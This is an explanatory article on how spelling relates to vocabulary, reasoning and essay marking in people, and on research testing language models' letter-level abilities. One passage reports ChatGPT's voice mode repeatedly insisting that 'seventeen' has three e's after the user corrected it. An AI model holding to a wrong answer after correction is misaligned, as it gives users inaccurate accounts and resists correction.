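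*Maternal Locus of Control in Pregnancy and Reading and Spelling Abilities* (Golding, Gregory and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about mothers' attitudes, but it also reports how the test scores of 5,338 children in a long-running British study correlated. Spelling at age nine correlated at 0.65 with reading comprehension and at 0.43 with IQ a year earlier. The comprehension figure is probably higher because the children had to read each passage themselves before answering questions about it, so a child who couldn't read the words would lose marks even if she could have followed the story by ear.

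The link between spelling and reading comprehension may be weaker in other writing systems. *The Effects of Orthographic Neighborhood Size and the Influence of Individual Differences* found a correlation of only 0.29 in 119 readers of Chinese.

| People tested | Ability compared with spelling | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,116 US children (Treiman and colleagues) | Reading single words | 0.96 |
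| The same children | Arithmetic problems, asked aloud | 0.58 |
| The same children | Vocabulary | 0.56 |
| 5,338 British children (Golding and colleagues) | Reading comprehension | 0.65 |
| The same children | IQ | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.56 means that spelling accounts for about 31% of the variance in vocabulary, because 0.56² = 0.31. To see what that implies for one child, suppose that both scores follow a bell curve and that *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Then:

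expected *z* for vocabulary = 0.56 × *z* for spelling

Because spelling and vocabulary correlate at 0.56, a child who spells one standard deviation below average (worse than about 84% of children) has an expected vocabulary only 0.56 standard deviations below average. Actual vocabularies scatter around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.56²), or about 0.83, so about one in four such children has an above-average vocabulary. The same calculation for IQ, which correlates less strongly with spelling, gives about one in three.

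If you picked two children at random and guessed that the better speller had the larger vocabulary, you would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That advantage is real but too small to justify decisions about a child's education. It also depends on knowing each child's score on a whole spelling test, and a single misspelt word is much weaker evidence.

### Poor spelling with good vocabulary and reasoning

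Dyslexia is a difficulty in learning to read or spell words that persists despite adequate teaching. Reading often improves by adulthood while spelling stays poor, and psychologists may then call the condition developmental dysgraphia.

*Developmental Dysgraphia as a Reading System and Transfer Problem* (Fletcher-Flinn, 2016) describes BT, a 15-year-old at school in New Zealand. His verbal IQ was 127 (the average is 100), and his vocabulary was above average. He had been slow to learn to read but now read within the normal range for his age. He spelled at the level of a nine-year-old, writing "kichin" for "kitchen", "resnabal" for "reasonable" and "lowqashus" for "loquacious".

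BT did no better when he typed, so his poor handwriting wasn't to blame. He could also recognise most of his mistakes, and accepted only six of 34 misspellings as correct. His most surprising habit was leaving out the *u* after *q*, as in "qwantity" and "eqment", although this is one of the most reliable patterns in English. Fletcher-Flinn suggests that because BT learned to read late, he built up a smaller stock of such patterns and had to rely on sound where he lacked one. Nobody asked him to define the words he misspelled. He may not have known what "loquacious" meant, but given his scores, he very probably knew what a kitchen was.

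BT is unusual, but his case is consistent with the correlations. If the British correlation of 0.43 applies to teenagers, about one in fifty people with his overall IQ of 123 would spell as badly as he did or worse, which is a lot of people in a country with millions of schoolchildren.

Group studies of adults with dyslexia consistently show that spelling can stay poor when reasoning is normal. In *Text Reading Fluency and Text Reading Comprehension*, dyslexic university students did worse than skilled readers at writing dictated words but scored similarly on vocabulary, general knowledge, listening comprehension and non-verbal reasoning.

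The evidence on vocabulary is more mixed. The dyslexic adults in *Visual word learning in adults with dyslexia* reasoned as well as the comparison group but had lower vocabulary scores, averaging 56.5 against 63.7. The general population averages 50 on that test, so the dyslexic group was still above average. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* describes studies that found no difference in vocabulary, one study in which dyslexic adults gave better definitions than other adults, and a meta-analysis in which they did worse overall. Some disadvantage would be unsurprising, since people learn many rarer words from books.

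British and American universities, however, select students partly on ability, so dyslexic students who get in probably have strengths that make up for poor reading and spelling. *Cognitive Profile of Students Who Enter Higher Education* reduced this selection effect by testing students in Belgium, where nearly anyone who finishes secondary school can start a degree. It compared 100 dyslexic first-year students with 100 non-dyslexic students of the same age, sex and field of study. The dyslexic students were much worse at reading and spelling but did equally well on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Some selection remains, because dyslexic school-leavers who expect to fail may never apply.

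Diagnosis can also select for normal intelligence. The definition of dyslexia used in Belgium excludes people whose difficulties can be attributed to low intelligence, so a group of dyslexic students will tend to have normal intelligence however spelling and intelligence are related in everyone else. *Project DyAdd* reviewed several lines of work on dyslexia and found that papers often described people as having "normal IQ" without giving figures or properly matching the groups. These studies therefore show that poor spelling and good reasoning can occur in the same person, but not how often they do.

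The number of errors also depends on the language. *Spelling impairments in Spanish dyslexic adults* compared 20 adults with dyslexia and 20 without. Both groups averaged 15 years of education. On words that can't be spelled from sound alone, such as *televisión*, where a *b* would sound the same as the *v*, the dyslexic adults got 91% right and the others 97%. The dyslexic adults also took longer to begin writing and to finish, and rare and long words slowed them more. An employer reading a letter from one of them might notice nothing, whereas an English speaker with a similar difficulty could make a mistake in every other line. The study didn't test vocabulary or reasoning, so their education is the only sign of what they understood.

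*Morphological knowledge and spelling in French-speaking adults with developmental dyslexia* found only weak and inconsistent correlations between vocabulary and spelling, both in dyslexic adults and in the comparison group. If vocabulary strongly influenced spelling, the dyslexic adults who knew more words should also have spelled better than the other dyslexic adults.

### Reading words well and understanding little

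Other children, whom psychologists call poor comprehenders, read aloud accurately but have trouble understanding what they read. *The interface between spoken and written language* gives one criterion: an accuracy score of at least 90, a comprehension score of no more than 90, and a gap of at least one standard deviation between the two scores. In a nationally representative sample of 1,324 children in the UK, 3.3% met this criterion, though the figure depends on the cut-offs used.

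A theory called the simple view of reading explains how such children differ from those with dyslexia:

*R* = *D* × *C*

In the formula *R* = *D* × *C*, *R* is reading comprehension, *D* is decoding, or turning print into words, and *C* is the understanding of language. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. A dyslexic child with 0.4 for decoding and 0.9 for language scores 0.36 on reading comprehension, and so does a poor comprehender with 0.9 for decoding and 0.4 for language. A teacher with only the comprehension scores couldn't tell them apart. If she also looked at their spelling, she might well conclude that the dyslexic child understood less, even though that child would follow a spoken lesson much better than the other child.

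The theory predicts that poor comprehenders will have trouble with spoken language too, and many studies have found that they do. *Narrative text comprehension* describes a comparison by Kate Nation and Margaret Snowling in which poor comprehenders aged about nine handled speech sounds as well as good comprehenders but did worse on vocabulary and other tests of meaning.

*Reading profiles in secondary school* cites earlier research in which spelling was a relative strength of poor comprehenders, but the poor comprehenders in its own sample spelled significantly worse than typical readers. Both findings could be true, since a child may spell better than they comprehend and still spell worse than typical readers. Good spelling doesn't guarantee good comprehension, but not all poor comprehenders spell well.

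Hyperlexia is a more extreme case, in which children learn to read words unusually early or well but their understanding lags far behind. Many hyperlexic children are autistic, and *Measuring the Emergence of Specific Abilities in Young Children* says hyperlexia can grow out of an intense interest in one subject. A milder gap is common in autism. According to *Reading and Writing Skills in Adolescents With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, many studies have found that autistic people without an intellectual disability decode words better than they understand texts. *Reading comprehension differences between children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* found that autistic children with low cognitive ability read invented words as efficiently as those with intact cognitive ability, though the groups were small.

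Nearly all of this evidence concerns reading aloud. Reading and spelling go together closely in most children, so hyperlexic children may also spell well, but that correlation comes from children who mostly aren't hyperlexic. Luo and Su (2023), in *Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia*, give some reason to doubt that it extends to hyperlexic children. They found that a Chinese-speaking boy with hyperlexia could recognise real characters normally but knew less than other children about how characters are built from their components. He might have found writing harder than reading, because writing a character from memory requires producing those components.

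### How spelling and meaning could support each other

The best argument for a real link between spelling and meaning is the psychologist Charles Perfetti's lexical quality hypothesis. It holds that knowing a word means knowing its spelling, sound and meaning and connecting them firmly, and that people know some words better than others. Someone who knows "naval" well knows exactly how to spell it and doesn't confuse it with "navel". A person who knows it less well might read it correctly in a sentence about ships but be unable to spell it, or hesitate over what it means.

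Knowledge of a word's spelling, sound and meaning can reinforce one another while a child is learning. A child who recognises printed words quickly and precisely has more attention left for the text, and so picks up the meanings of new words from it. A child who already knows a word from conversation has a sound and a meaning to attach the letters to when she first sees it in print. Even before then, she may have guessed part of the spelling from the sound. Better readers also read more, which improves their spelling and vocabulary.

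*The effect of spelling errors on reading tasks* reports that Russian speakers, like speakers of several other languages, read commonly misspelled words more slowly, even when the words are spelled correctly and the reader knows the right spelling. The proposed explanation is that seeing the misspelling so often makes readers' memory of the correct spelling less precise. Imprecise spelling knowledge can therefore slow reading without causing an error. Knowing what words mean may help people learn to spell, since *Semantics impacts response to phonics through spelling intervention in children with dyslexia* found that children's knowledge of word meanings affected how they responded to spelling lessons.

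The evidence from correlations is weaker. In *Individual differences in adult handwritten spelling-to-dictation*, adults with larger vocabularies wrote dictated words faster and made fewer mistakes. But the researchers used the vocabulary test as a measure of how much people had read, and reading more could explain both the larger vocabularies and the better spelling. Treiman and colleagues found that vocabulary and spelling correlated at 0.52 in the younger half of their sample and 0.62 in the older half. The lexical quality hypothesis would predict this, but extra years of reading would also produce these correlations.

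Treiman and colleagues also found that vocabulary is more closely tied to reading (0.64) than to spelling (0.56), and they suggest some reasons. A child who isn't sure how to pronounce the printed word "naval" can try a long *a* and a short one, and notice that only the first makes a word she has heard. Knowing the word doesn't help her choose its letters in the same way. She may also see a rare word in books often enough to learn its meaning but not to remember its spelling. So even if Perfetti is right, people will understand many words they can't spell.

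The hypothesis can hold for most people despite BT and hyperlexic children, because it describes only the usual way of learning words. A dyslexic child may gain little from print but learn the same meanings from conversation, lessons, films and being read to. A hyperlexic child may learn many written words through a fascination with print, without learning much about what they refer to. In both cases, print and meaning no longer reinforce each other in the usual way. Such children lower the overall correlation a little, but there are too few of them to remove it.

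In a 2010 study, Emilio Ferrer and colleagues followed children's reading and IQ over several years. In typical readers, each helped to predict later changes in the other. The researchers could not detect this mutual influence in dyslexic readers, and concluded that reading and intelligence develop more independently in them. This would explain how a child can be bright, and keep getting better at reasoning, while remaining a poor reader.

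The study measured reading, not spelling, but the two are so closely related that the result probably applies to both. A link is also easier to miss in a small group, and dyslexic readers are a minority in this kind of research. They made up only 66 of the 312 people in a later paper from the same team, Ferrer, Shaywitz and colleagues' *Early reading at first grade predicts adult reading at age 42* (2023). It found that how well people read as adults was associated with both their reading in the first year of school and their progress over the first five years. Poor reading at school therefore often lasts for decades, and dyslexic adults who are misjudged because of their spelling may have been misjudged in the same way by their teachers at age six.

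### The same essay with and without spelling errors

To find out how much readers infer from spelling, researchers give different markers two copies of an essay that are identical except that one contains misspellings. Any difference in the marks must then come from the spelling or from chance. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of five such experiments. On average, the misspellings lowered the mark by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.56). An essay that would have ranked in the middle of the class would drop to about the 35th percentile.

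Spelling affected marks less than the other features examined. Grammatical errors lowered marks by 0.56 standard deviations, and poor but readable handwriting lowered school pupils' marks by 1.03.

The penalty didn't depend in any obvious way on the number of errors. It was largest, at 0.59, in an experiment where 3% of the words were misspelled, and there was none in the experiment with the most errors, where 13% were misspelled. With only five experiments and different essays in each, the lack of a pattern could easily be chance. Four of the five date from the 1960s, when markers were less likely to take a misspelling as a sign that the writer hadn't run a spell checker. Graham, Harris and Hebert point out that nobody had tested whether one or two errors in a hundred words are enough to lower a mark.

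In one large experiment, 480 classroom teachers graded versions of an exam answer that differed in neatness and had 0, 6, 12 or 18 spelling errors. Neither neatness nor the number of errors significantly affected the grades. The average penalty for spelling errors is still reasonably well supported, but any given teacher may not apply it to a given essay.

### Whether markers can ignore spelling

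A lower mark for poor spelling is fair if the marker is supposed to assess spelling. In four of the five experiments, however, the markers were scoring the content. In two of these, by Jon Marshall, alone or with Dale Scannell, markers were told to judge a history essay only on what it said, and they still gave misspelled versions lower marks.

Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, studied which judgments spelling affects. They gave 51 trainee teachers four essays, two good and two weak, by secondary-school students learning English. Each essay had a version with one spelling or punctuation error per hundred words and another with seven. The trainees marked every essay on separate scales. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of the extra errors and of the real difference between good and weak essays on each scale.

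| Scale | Effect of extra errors | Effect of real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 2.52 | 1.66 |
| Vocabulary | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 2.45 |
| Completing the task | 0.67 | 1.88 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| Support for arguments | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.29 (not significant) | 1.45 |

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one feature affects the judgment of another that should be independent of it. Some of the effects in the table are easier to excuse than others. The added errors included missing full stops and misplaced commas, which a marker might reasonably treat as bad grammar, and a marker may find it hard to count a badly misspelled word as good vocabulary. But the errors didn't change the order of the paragraphs or the reasons the students gave for their opinions. Real quality affected the trainees'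 scores on every content scale much more than spelling did, but they still let spelling influence their judgment.

In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned 30 of 66 trainees that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments. The warning reduced the effect of spelling errors on some scales, but knowing about the bias was apparently not enough to remove it. The warned trainees gave almost the same marks for supporting arguments whether an essay had few errors or many, averaging 2.72 and 2.65 out of 4. The warning also reduced the effect on marks for vocabulary and task completion. It made no significant difference to marks for grammar or for the organisation of paragraphs, where the warned trainees still gave 3.07 to essays with few errors and 2.62 to essays with many.

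One reason may be that markers are so busy with spelling that they barely notice more serious problems. Furer et al. (2026), in *High and low-scope errors*, tracked the gaze of 58 trainee teachers in Switzerland as they assessed eight texts. Spelling errors drew the trainees' attention and affected their marks, but errors of coherence and vocabulary did neither. Incoherence is also harder to spot than a misspelling, because the marker has to follow the argument.

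Other qualities of an essay can also produce halo effects. *testing teacher judgments comprehensively* analysed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee teachers and found that the quality of an essay's content and the quality of its language each affected how they rated its other aspects. Their rankings of the essays were still moderately to highly accurate. Most of the recent experiments tested trainees marking work in English as a foreign language. Experienced teachers marking history or science might do better, but the older experiments give little reason to expect this. One of them tested 150 practising teachers and found a penalty of 0.50 standard deviations in content marks.

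### What readers infer about the writer

Readers also judge the writer by spelling errors, and may suspect carelessness or a lack of ability. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* cites research in which errors affected how intelligent, competent and trustworthy people thought a writer was.

An experiment with undergraduates suggests that readers treat spelling errors at least partly as a sign of carelessness, rather than of not understanding the words. The students thought less of an essay and of its author's abilities when it contained errors that a spell checker would normally catch, and they were more inclined to blame the writer than the software. If they had mainly been judging whether the writer understood the words, homophone errors such as "plane" for "plain" should have worried them at least as much, because choosing the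 right spelling depends on meaning. Spell checkers usually miss homophone errors, so they are poor evidence of carelessness.

Either inference might be reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else about the writer. Spelling ability correlates with vocabulary and IQ, and is somewhat related to how well children write. In *Spelling Performance of Portuguese Children*, misspellings accounted for 12% of the variance in the quality of children's texts in grade 2, 11% in grade 4 and only 4% in grade 6. An employer choosing between two strangers based on one sentence from each would do slightly better than chance by picking the better speller.

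A marker is in a different position, because the essay is direct evidence of what the student knows about the subject. If a student clearly and correctly explains the causes of a war, the marker learns almost nothing more about their understanding from their spelling. When the explanation is muddled, spelling might help the marker a little to guess what the student meant. But a marker who takes content marks off a clear answer because of its spelling is giving a weak clue more weight than direct evidence, and students like BT will lose the most from this.

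## Tests of language models on letters and on meaning

A teacher can ignore a student's spelling mistakes when judging what the student understands. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by giving it one task that depends on letters and another that doesn't. The two tasks have to be alike in other respects, because a model might fail the letter task only by misunderstanding the question.

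### The same instruction for letters and for words

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) dealt with this problem by pairing letter tasks with word tasks of the same form. For example, a model might have to add a *t* after every *e* in a word, and add "red" after every "the" in a sentence. Other pairs involved deleting, replacing or swapping letters or words, or saying whether a word contained a letter or a sentence contained a word. The sentences had three to ten words, about as many as the test words had letters. Each prompt included four worked examples.

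A model that adds the word correctly but not the letter must have understood the instruction. Goodall made a similar check by asking AM and AN to repeat the invented words he had dictated.

Edman and colleagues tested models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models did very well at writing out common words with spaces between the letters. They did much worse at saying whether a word contained a given letter, although they could usually say whether a sentence contained a given word. The gap was widest for Command-R+, which was 72.8 percentage points less accurate at inserting letters than at inserting words. These models had learned the spellings but couldn't reliably use them.

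Only one pair of tasks concerned meaning. In one task, the models had to choose which of two candidates was closer in spelling to a given word, and in the other, which was more closely related to it in meaning. All but one of the models chose correctly 76% to 93% of the time on the meaning task. Only Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models did clearly better than guessing on the spelling task. The spelling instruction used a technical term, "Levenshtein distance", for the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another, but the models did about as badly when the researchers asked which word was "closer in spelling".

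But the meaning task was easy. The researchers used word embeddings to choose one clearly related candidate and one clearly unrelated one, and they counted opposites such as "good" and "bad" as related, so a model could pass by learning only which words tend to occur in similar contexts. Comprehension tests that a patient can pass by telling animals from plants have the same weakness. The *CUTE* results are good evidence that the models understood the instructions, but much weaker evidence that they understood the words.

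### Whether tokenization explains the errors

The usual explanation for these failures is that the model receives tokens, which hide the letters. Edman and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the real words with random consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers have no token for such a string, so they split it into pieces averaging 1.6 letters, compared with 5.4 for the real words. The models did at least as well on the random strings as on the real words in every letter task except joining separate letters into a string, where a model would occasionally turn "c q n r w" into "conquer".

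This also makes a failure of understanding a less likely cause. The patient LB made the same errors in invented words as in familiar ones, while the models generally did better on meaningless strings than on meaningful ones.

Tokenization doesn't explain everything. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten letters and tested seven models on four kinds of question. None of the models had a thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

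| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are in "balloon"? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where is the first *e* in "cheese"? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where is the last *n* in "cinnamon"? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry type of question was the easiest of the four. Uzan and Pinter found that accuracy in counting a letter fell as the true count rose (an average correlation of −0.31) and as the word got longer (−0.21). The number of tokens in the word was barely related to accuracy (−0.05). Different models rarely miscounted the same words, though they might have if some words were inherently hard to count.

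On the two questions about a letter's position, by contrast, GPT-4o was less accurate when the letter was inside a longer token. The correlation was about −0.25 for both questions, stronger than for any other feature tested. A long token apparently makes a letter harder to locate, even if the model has learned that the token contains it.

The counting result has two weaknesses as evidence against tokenization as the cause of the errors. First, the models tended to undercount. A model that tends to guess low will be right when a letter occurs once and wrong when it occurs three times, so this habit could produce the correlation with the true count. Second, every model received tokens. Comparing words split into two tokens with words split into three shows whether how a word is split matters, but not how well a model would count if it had learned from single letters.

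In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Nan Xu and Xuezhe Ma tested whether language models miscount letters entirely because tokenization hides them. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of a word, and in another test they forced the tokenizer to give each letter its own token. The models counted no better overall, and sometimes did worse, so the researchers rejected the tokenization explanation.

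Uzan and Pinter object that adding characters makes the input longer, noisier and unlike the text that the models learned from. This is reasonable, since a model that has learned from whole tokens might get little meaning from separate letters. But another experiment in *LLM The Genius Paradox* suggests that the models could get the meaning of a whole review from separate letters, even though they could fail to count the letters in one word. They classified film reviews as positive or negative with over 90% accuracy, and did only slightly worse when the reviews were split into letters.

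The two sets of results can both be right, because none of the *CUTE* tasks required counting. Smaller tokens helped models edit strings, as one would expect if larger tokens had obscured the letters. Counting requires a further step, which models may get wrong even when every letter is visible, as ChatGPT did in Language Log's example.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* also tested a theoretical prediction that words with more distinct letters would be harder. The researchers varied the number of distinct letters while keeping word length constant, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. When they varied the length instead, accuracy fell steadily beyond about ten letters.

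### How far models can count

A model does not need to know how to spell to count copies of the same symbol. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred versions of language models to count the items in lists such as "a, a, a, a", making the lists longer until each model failed. Every model's limit was far below the amount of text it could accept, although newer models could often count further.

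As the lists grew, most models' accuracy fell suddenly rather than gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to its limit and then gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. The smaller Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and soon began answering 60 or 100.

A later version of the paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), defines the limit more carefully. It treats a model's accuracy as having one value, *p*₁, for lists of up to τ items and another, *p*₂, for longer ones:

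*p*₁ > ½ > *p*₂

The limit τ is then the length beyond which the model gives the exact count at most half the time. Without this condition, a model whose accuracy fell from 100% to 95% would appear to have reached its limit, although it could still count.

Dai and Fan concluded that all language models are incapable of basic counting. That seems too strong for a model that gives the exact answer for dozens of items, since a person who loses track after 300 identical letters still knows how to count. But that person would probably be wrong by a few and wouldn't suddenly answer 1,000. Changing the repeated symbol or the separator also changed how many items several models could count correctly. This is better evidence for Dai and Fan's conclusion, because someone who understands the rule for counting can apply it to x's as easily as to a's.

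Counting errors also increased when GPT-5.4 mini had to answer a reasoning or programming question at the same time. Keeping a second count interfered less. Dai and Fan suggest that counting and problem-solving draw on the same limited resource. If so, some miscounts are performance errors, like a letter a writer drops while thinking about the next sentence.

Counting dots in an image is another test that doesn't involve spelling. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports how many dots models can count with 80% accuracy. When answering directly, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached about 150 dots, but these estimates are imprecise, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit could be as low as 50. Above their limits, both models tended to undercount. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B reached only six dots.

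These limits can't by themselves explain why a model would count two r's in "strawberry", because even Gemma's limit is far above three. A model that can count twenty a's in a list and write out the letters of "strawberry" has both abilities the question requires. It probably can't combine them reliably without writing anything down.

### What thinking changes

Models do better on letter tasks when they write down their working, as this explanation predicts. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of 500 words. When it reasoned before answering, it got close to 100% on this and three other letter tasks. Models trained for programming also solved the problems perfectly by writing a short program, but failed when they answered in ordinary language. Extra training in mathematics made no obvious difference.

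Spelling a word out gives each letter its own token, which the model can then read as it continues, and gives the model somewhere to keep a running count. In Dai and Fan's tests with lists of identical a's, models with thinking modes often produced several times as many tokens as versions without them, but could count only slightly further, and sometimes less far. Thinking may have helped so little because every item in such a list is already visible, so spelling it out reveals nothing new.

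*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on more practical letter tasks. Models had to work out a final text from a record of keystrokes and backspaces, hide digits in a phone number, decode ciphers and find five pieces in a row on a game board drawn with typed characters. The researchers compared models with and without thinking modes, and tested OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort.

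*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered English, Chinese and Korean, with nearly 36,000 questions in ten types of task. It also measured the effect of telling some models to think step by step. The table shows results from all three studies of thinking on letter and word tasks.

| Task | Model | Little or no thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | GPT-4o | 82.4% | Close to 100% |
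| Working out a text from keystrokes | DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 94% |
| Finding diagonal lines on a game board | o4-mini | 42% | 97% |
| Encoding and decoding ciphers exactly | o4-mini | 14% | 38% |
| Average of the ten *TASE* tasks | o1-mini | 24.6% | 37.3% |

Comparisons within a single model are the most useful, because DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 differed in training as well as settings. The higher setting more than doubled o4-mini's score on the board task but used about six times as many tokens. Anyone who reports that a model can or can't handle letters therefore has to say how much thinking it did.

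Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 aligned 24% of tables correctly, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, while producing about 36 times as many tokens. Hou and colleagues also controlled the length of a small model's reasoning about sequences such as DNA. Its answers improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse, as it went over the same material again.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model in these letter tests. With thinking enabled, it worked out every text from its keystrokes, restored 91% of texts in which similar-looking characters had replaced letters, and identified 94% of the diagonal board positions correctly. It got only 40% of the ciphers exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, which means many had only a few wrong characters. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so these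 scores may well understate what the best models can now do.

*TASE* tested people as well as language models. Three native speakers of each of the test's languages answered a sample of the questions and averaged 89.2%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 65.6%. People scored 98.2% on counting the parts of words, which meant letters in English and components of characters in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.7% on this task and o3 scored 75.5%, both generating reasoning before answering, while GPT-4o scored 40.5%.

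The gap between o3 and people was much smaller in English. In a separate breakdown by language, which uses slightly different averages, o3 scored 86.7% in English and people scored 91.5%. In Korean, o3 scored 67.8% and people about 92%. The overall figure for o3 is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an English word like "strawberry".

Zhao and colleagues attribute the models' difficulty with the parts of words to "tokenizer blindness". But the models also did badly when they had to rearrange a list of words so that none stayed next to either of its old neighbours, which doesn't require looking inside the words. People succeeded 92.7% of the time, o3 31.6% and Claude Opus 4 3.7%. The difficulty here seems to have been keeping track of several constraints at once, which is closer to the counting problem than to being unable to see the letters.

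### Strawberry, blueberry and seventeen

A single famous question is a poor test, because a model may have learned the answer. In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Bluesky users reported that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry". One user typed the word in several ways, including with the letters separated, and got the same answer.

A programmer then asked ten models, 100 times each, how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine were right every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was sometimes wrong. When the programmer asked the same models how many b's are in "blueberry", the version of GPT-5 used for ordinary chat was frequently wrong, despite its perfect score on "strawberry". One of its wrong answers included the spelling "blueberrby", which contains three b's.

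The most likely explanation is that AI companies had put the strawberry question, or a lot of text discussing it, into their training data. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters if a model that can't count them would also give it. It is just as easy to read too much into a wrong answer. Most of the ten models answered the blueberry question perfectly, several of them without a reasoning step, so GPT-5's errors didn't reveal a limit that all language models share.

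A case from September 2026 shows even more clearly that a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, and repeated that there were three. It kept giving that answer even after the user pointed out the mistake several times.

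Tokenization can't fully explain this error, because the model produced every letter in the right order. It went wrong afterwards, either in counting the letters or in revising an answer it had already given. If a person did the same, we would doubt their attention, or perhaps their willingness to admit a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know what seventeen was.

The video also shows how easily people can test the wrong model. The voice mode said it was running on GPT-6, but according to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that it used an older model called GPT-Live-1. That model could pass difficult questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this conversation. The video is therefore evidence about GPT-Live-1 answering quickly in speech, not about GPT-6, let alone GPT-6 with time to think.

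### Letters and mathematics in the same model

Such failures seem stranger given what language models have achieved in mathematics. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs pointed out in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that models were solving historic problems while Google's AI Overview still suggested that there were p's in "Google". Models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

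Yank-Jacobs doubts that tokenization is to blame, because "strawberry" is so common that models must know its tokens well. But a model may see a token often without learning its letters, just as people who sail every weekend can say "yacht" thousands of times without learning to spell it.

The contrast with mathematics suggests a dissociation, but showing one requires both results to come from the same system in the same setting, just as it would require testing the same patient under the same conditions. A model may work on a proof for hours and use other software to check its steps, while a search summary or a voice assistant has to answer almost at once and often uses a smaller model.

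*LLM The Genius Paradox* comes closer to a proper comparison because the researchers gave the same nine models both letter questions and two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The standard tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which has arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Counting a letter | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
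| Llama 3 | 34.6% | 64.2% | 78.9% |
| InternLM 2 | 60.8% | 59.2% | 67.9% |

Llama 3 solved most of the arithmetic problems but counted letters correctly in only about a third of the words. By itself, this might mean only that counting letters is harder for models, but Shallice's remedy of comparing two patients on each test works for models too. InternLM 2 was 26 percentage points better than Llama 3 at counting letters, but 5 points worse on MMLU and 11 points worse on GSM8K. If letter counting simply reflected how much a model understood, Llama 3 should have been better at that too.

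The settings may still have differed, because models often write out their working for an arithmetic problem without being told to and may not do so for a question about letters. A stricter comparison would allow the same amount of thinking and the same tools for both kinds of question. This would be especially informative for the models now proving theorems.

The researchers also trained one ability and measured the effect on others. They trained Llama 3 on letter-counting examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. Its accuracy at counting how often a letter appears in a word rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, while its scores fell slightly on MMLU, from 64.3% to 62.8%, and on GSM8K, from 78.9% to 77.9%. The improvement didn't extend to counting the different letters in a word, where accuracy dropped from 57.8% to 35.0%.

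The training gave Llama 3 much of what it had lacked for counting letters, but its scores on six general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, changed by at most about four percentage points. Four scores fell and two rose. This is direct evidence against the assumption that whatever a model lacks when it miscounts letters, it also lacks when it deals with other subjects.

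## Looking inside language models and changing what they read

Training Llama 3 to count letters improved its counting and barely changed its other scores, but it did not show whether the model had lacked information about the letters in a word or had been unable to use that information for counting. To find out, researchers can examine the numbers inside a model while it works. They can also change how text is presented to the model, or deliberately damage the model, and see which abilities change.

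A model looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a few dozen layers. Each layer revises each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens. The last layer's list for the last token determines what the model writes next. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these lists at every layer.

### Finding letters with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the recorded numbers. To look for a word's third letter, they record the numbers for thousands of words, label each recording with the correct letter, and train the probe to predict the label. They then test it on words it hasn't seen. The simplest kind of probe gives each letter *c* a score:

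score(*c*) = **w**_c · **h**

Here **h** is the recorded list and **w**_c is the list of weights the probe has learned for letter c. The probe picks the letter with the highest score. If it is usually right, **h** must contain some information related to the third letter.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested four models with about seven billion parameters each. They gave each model three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a new word to spell. Every test word was a single token of at least five letters, so the tokenizer's splits could not reveal any letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of the words without a mistake, while Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9%.

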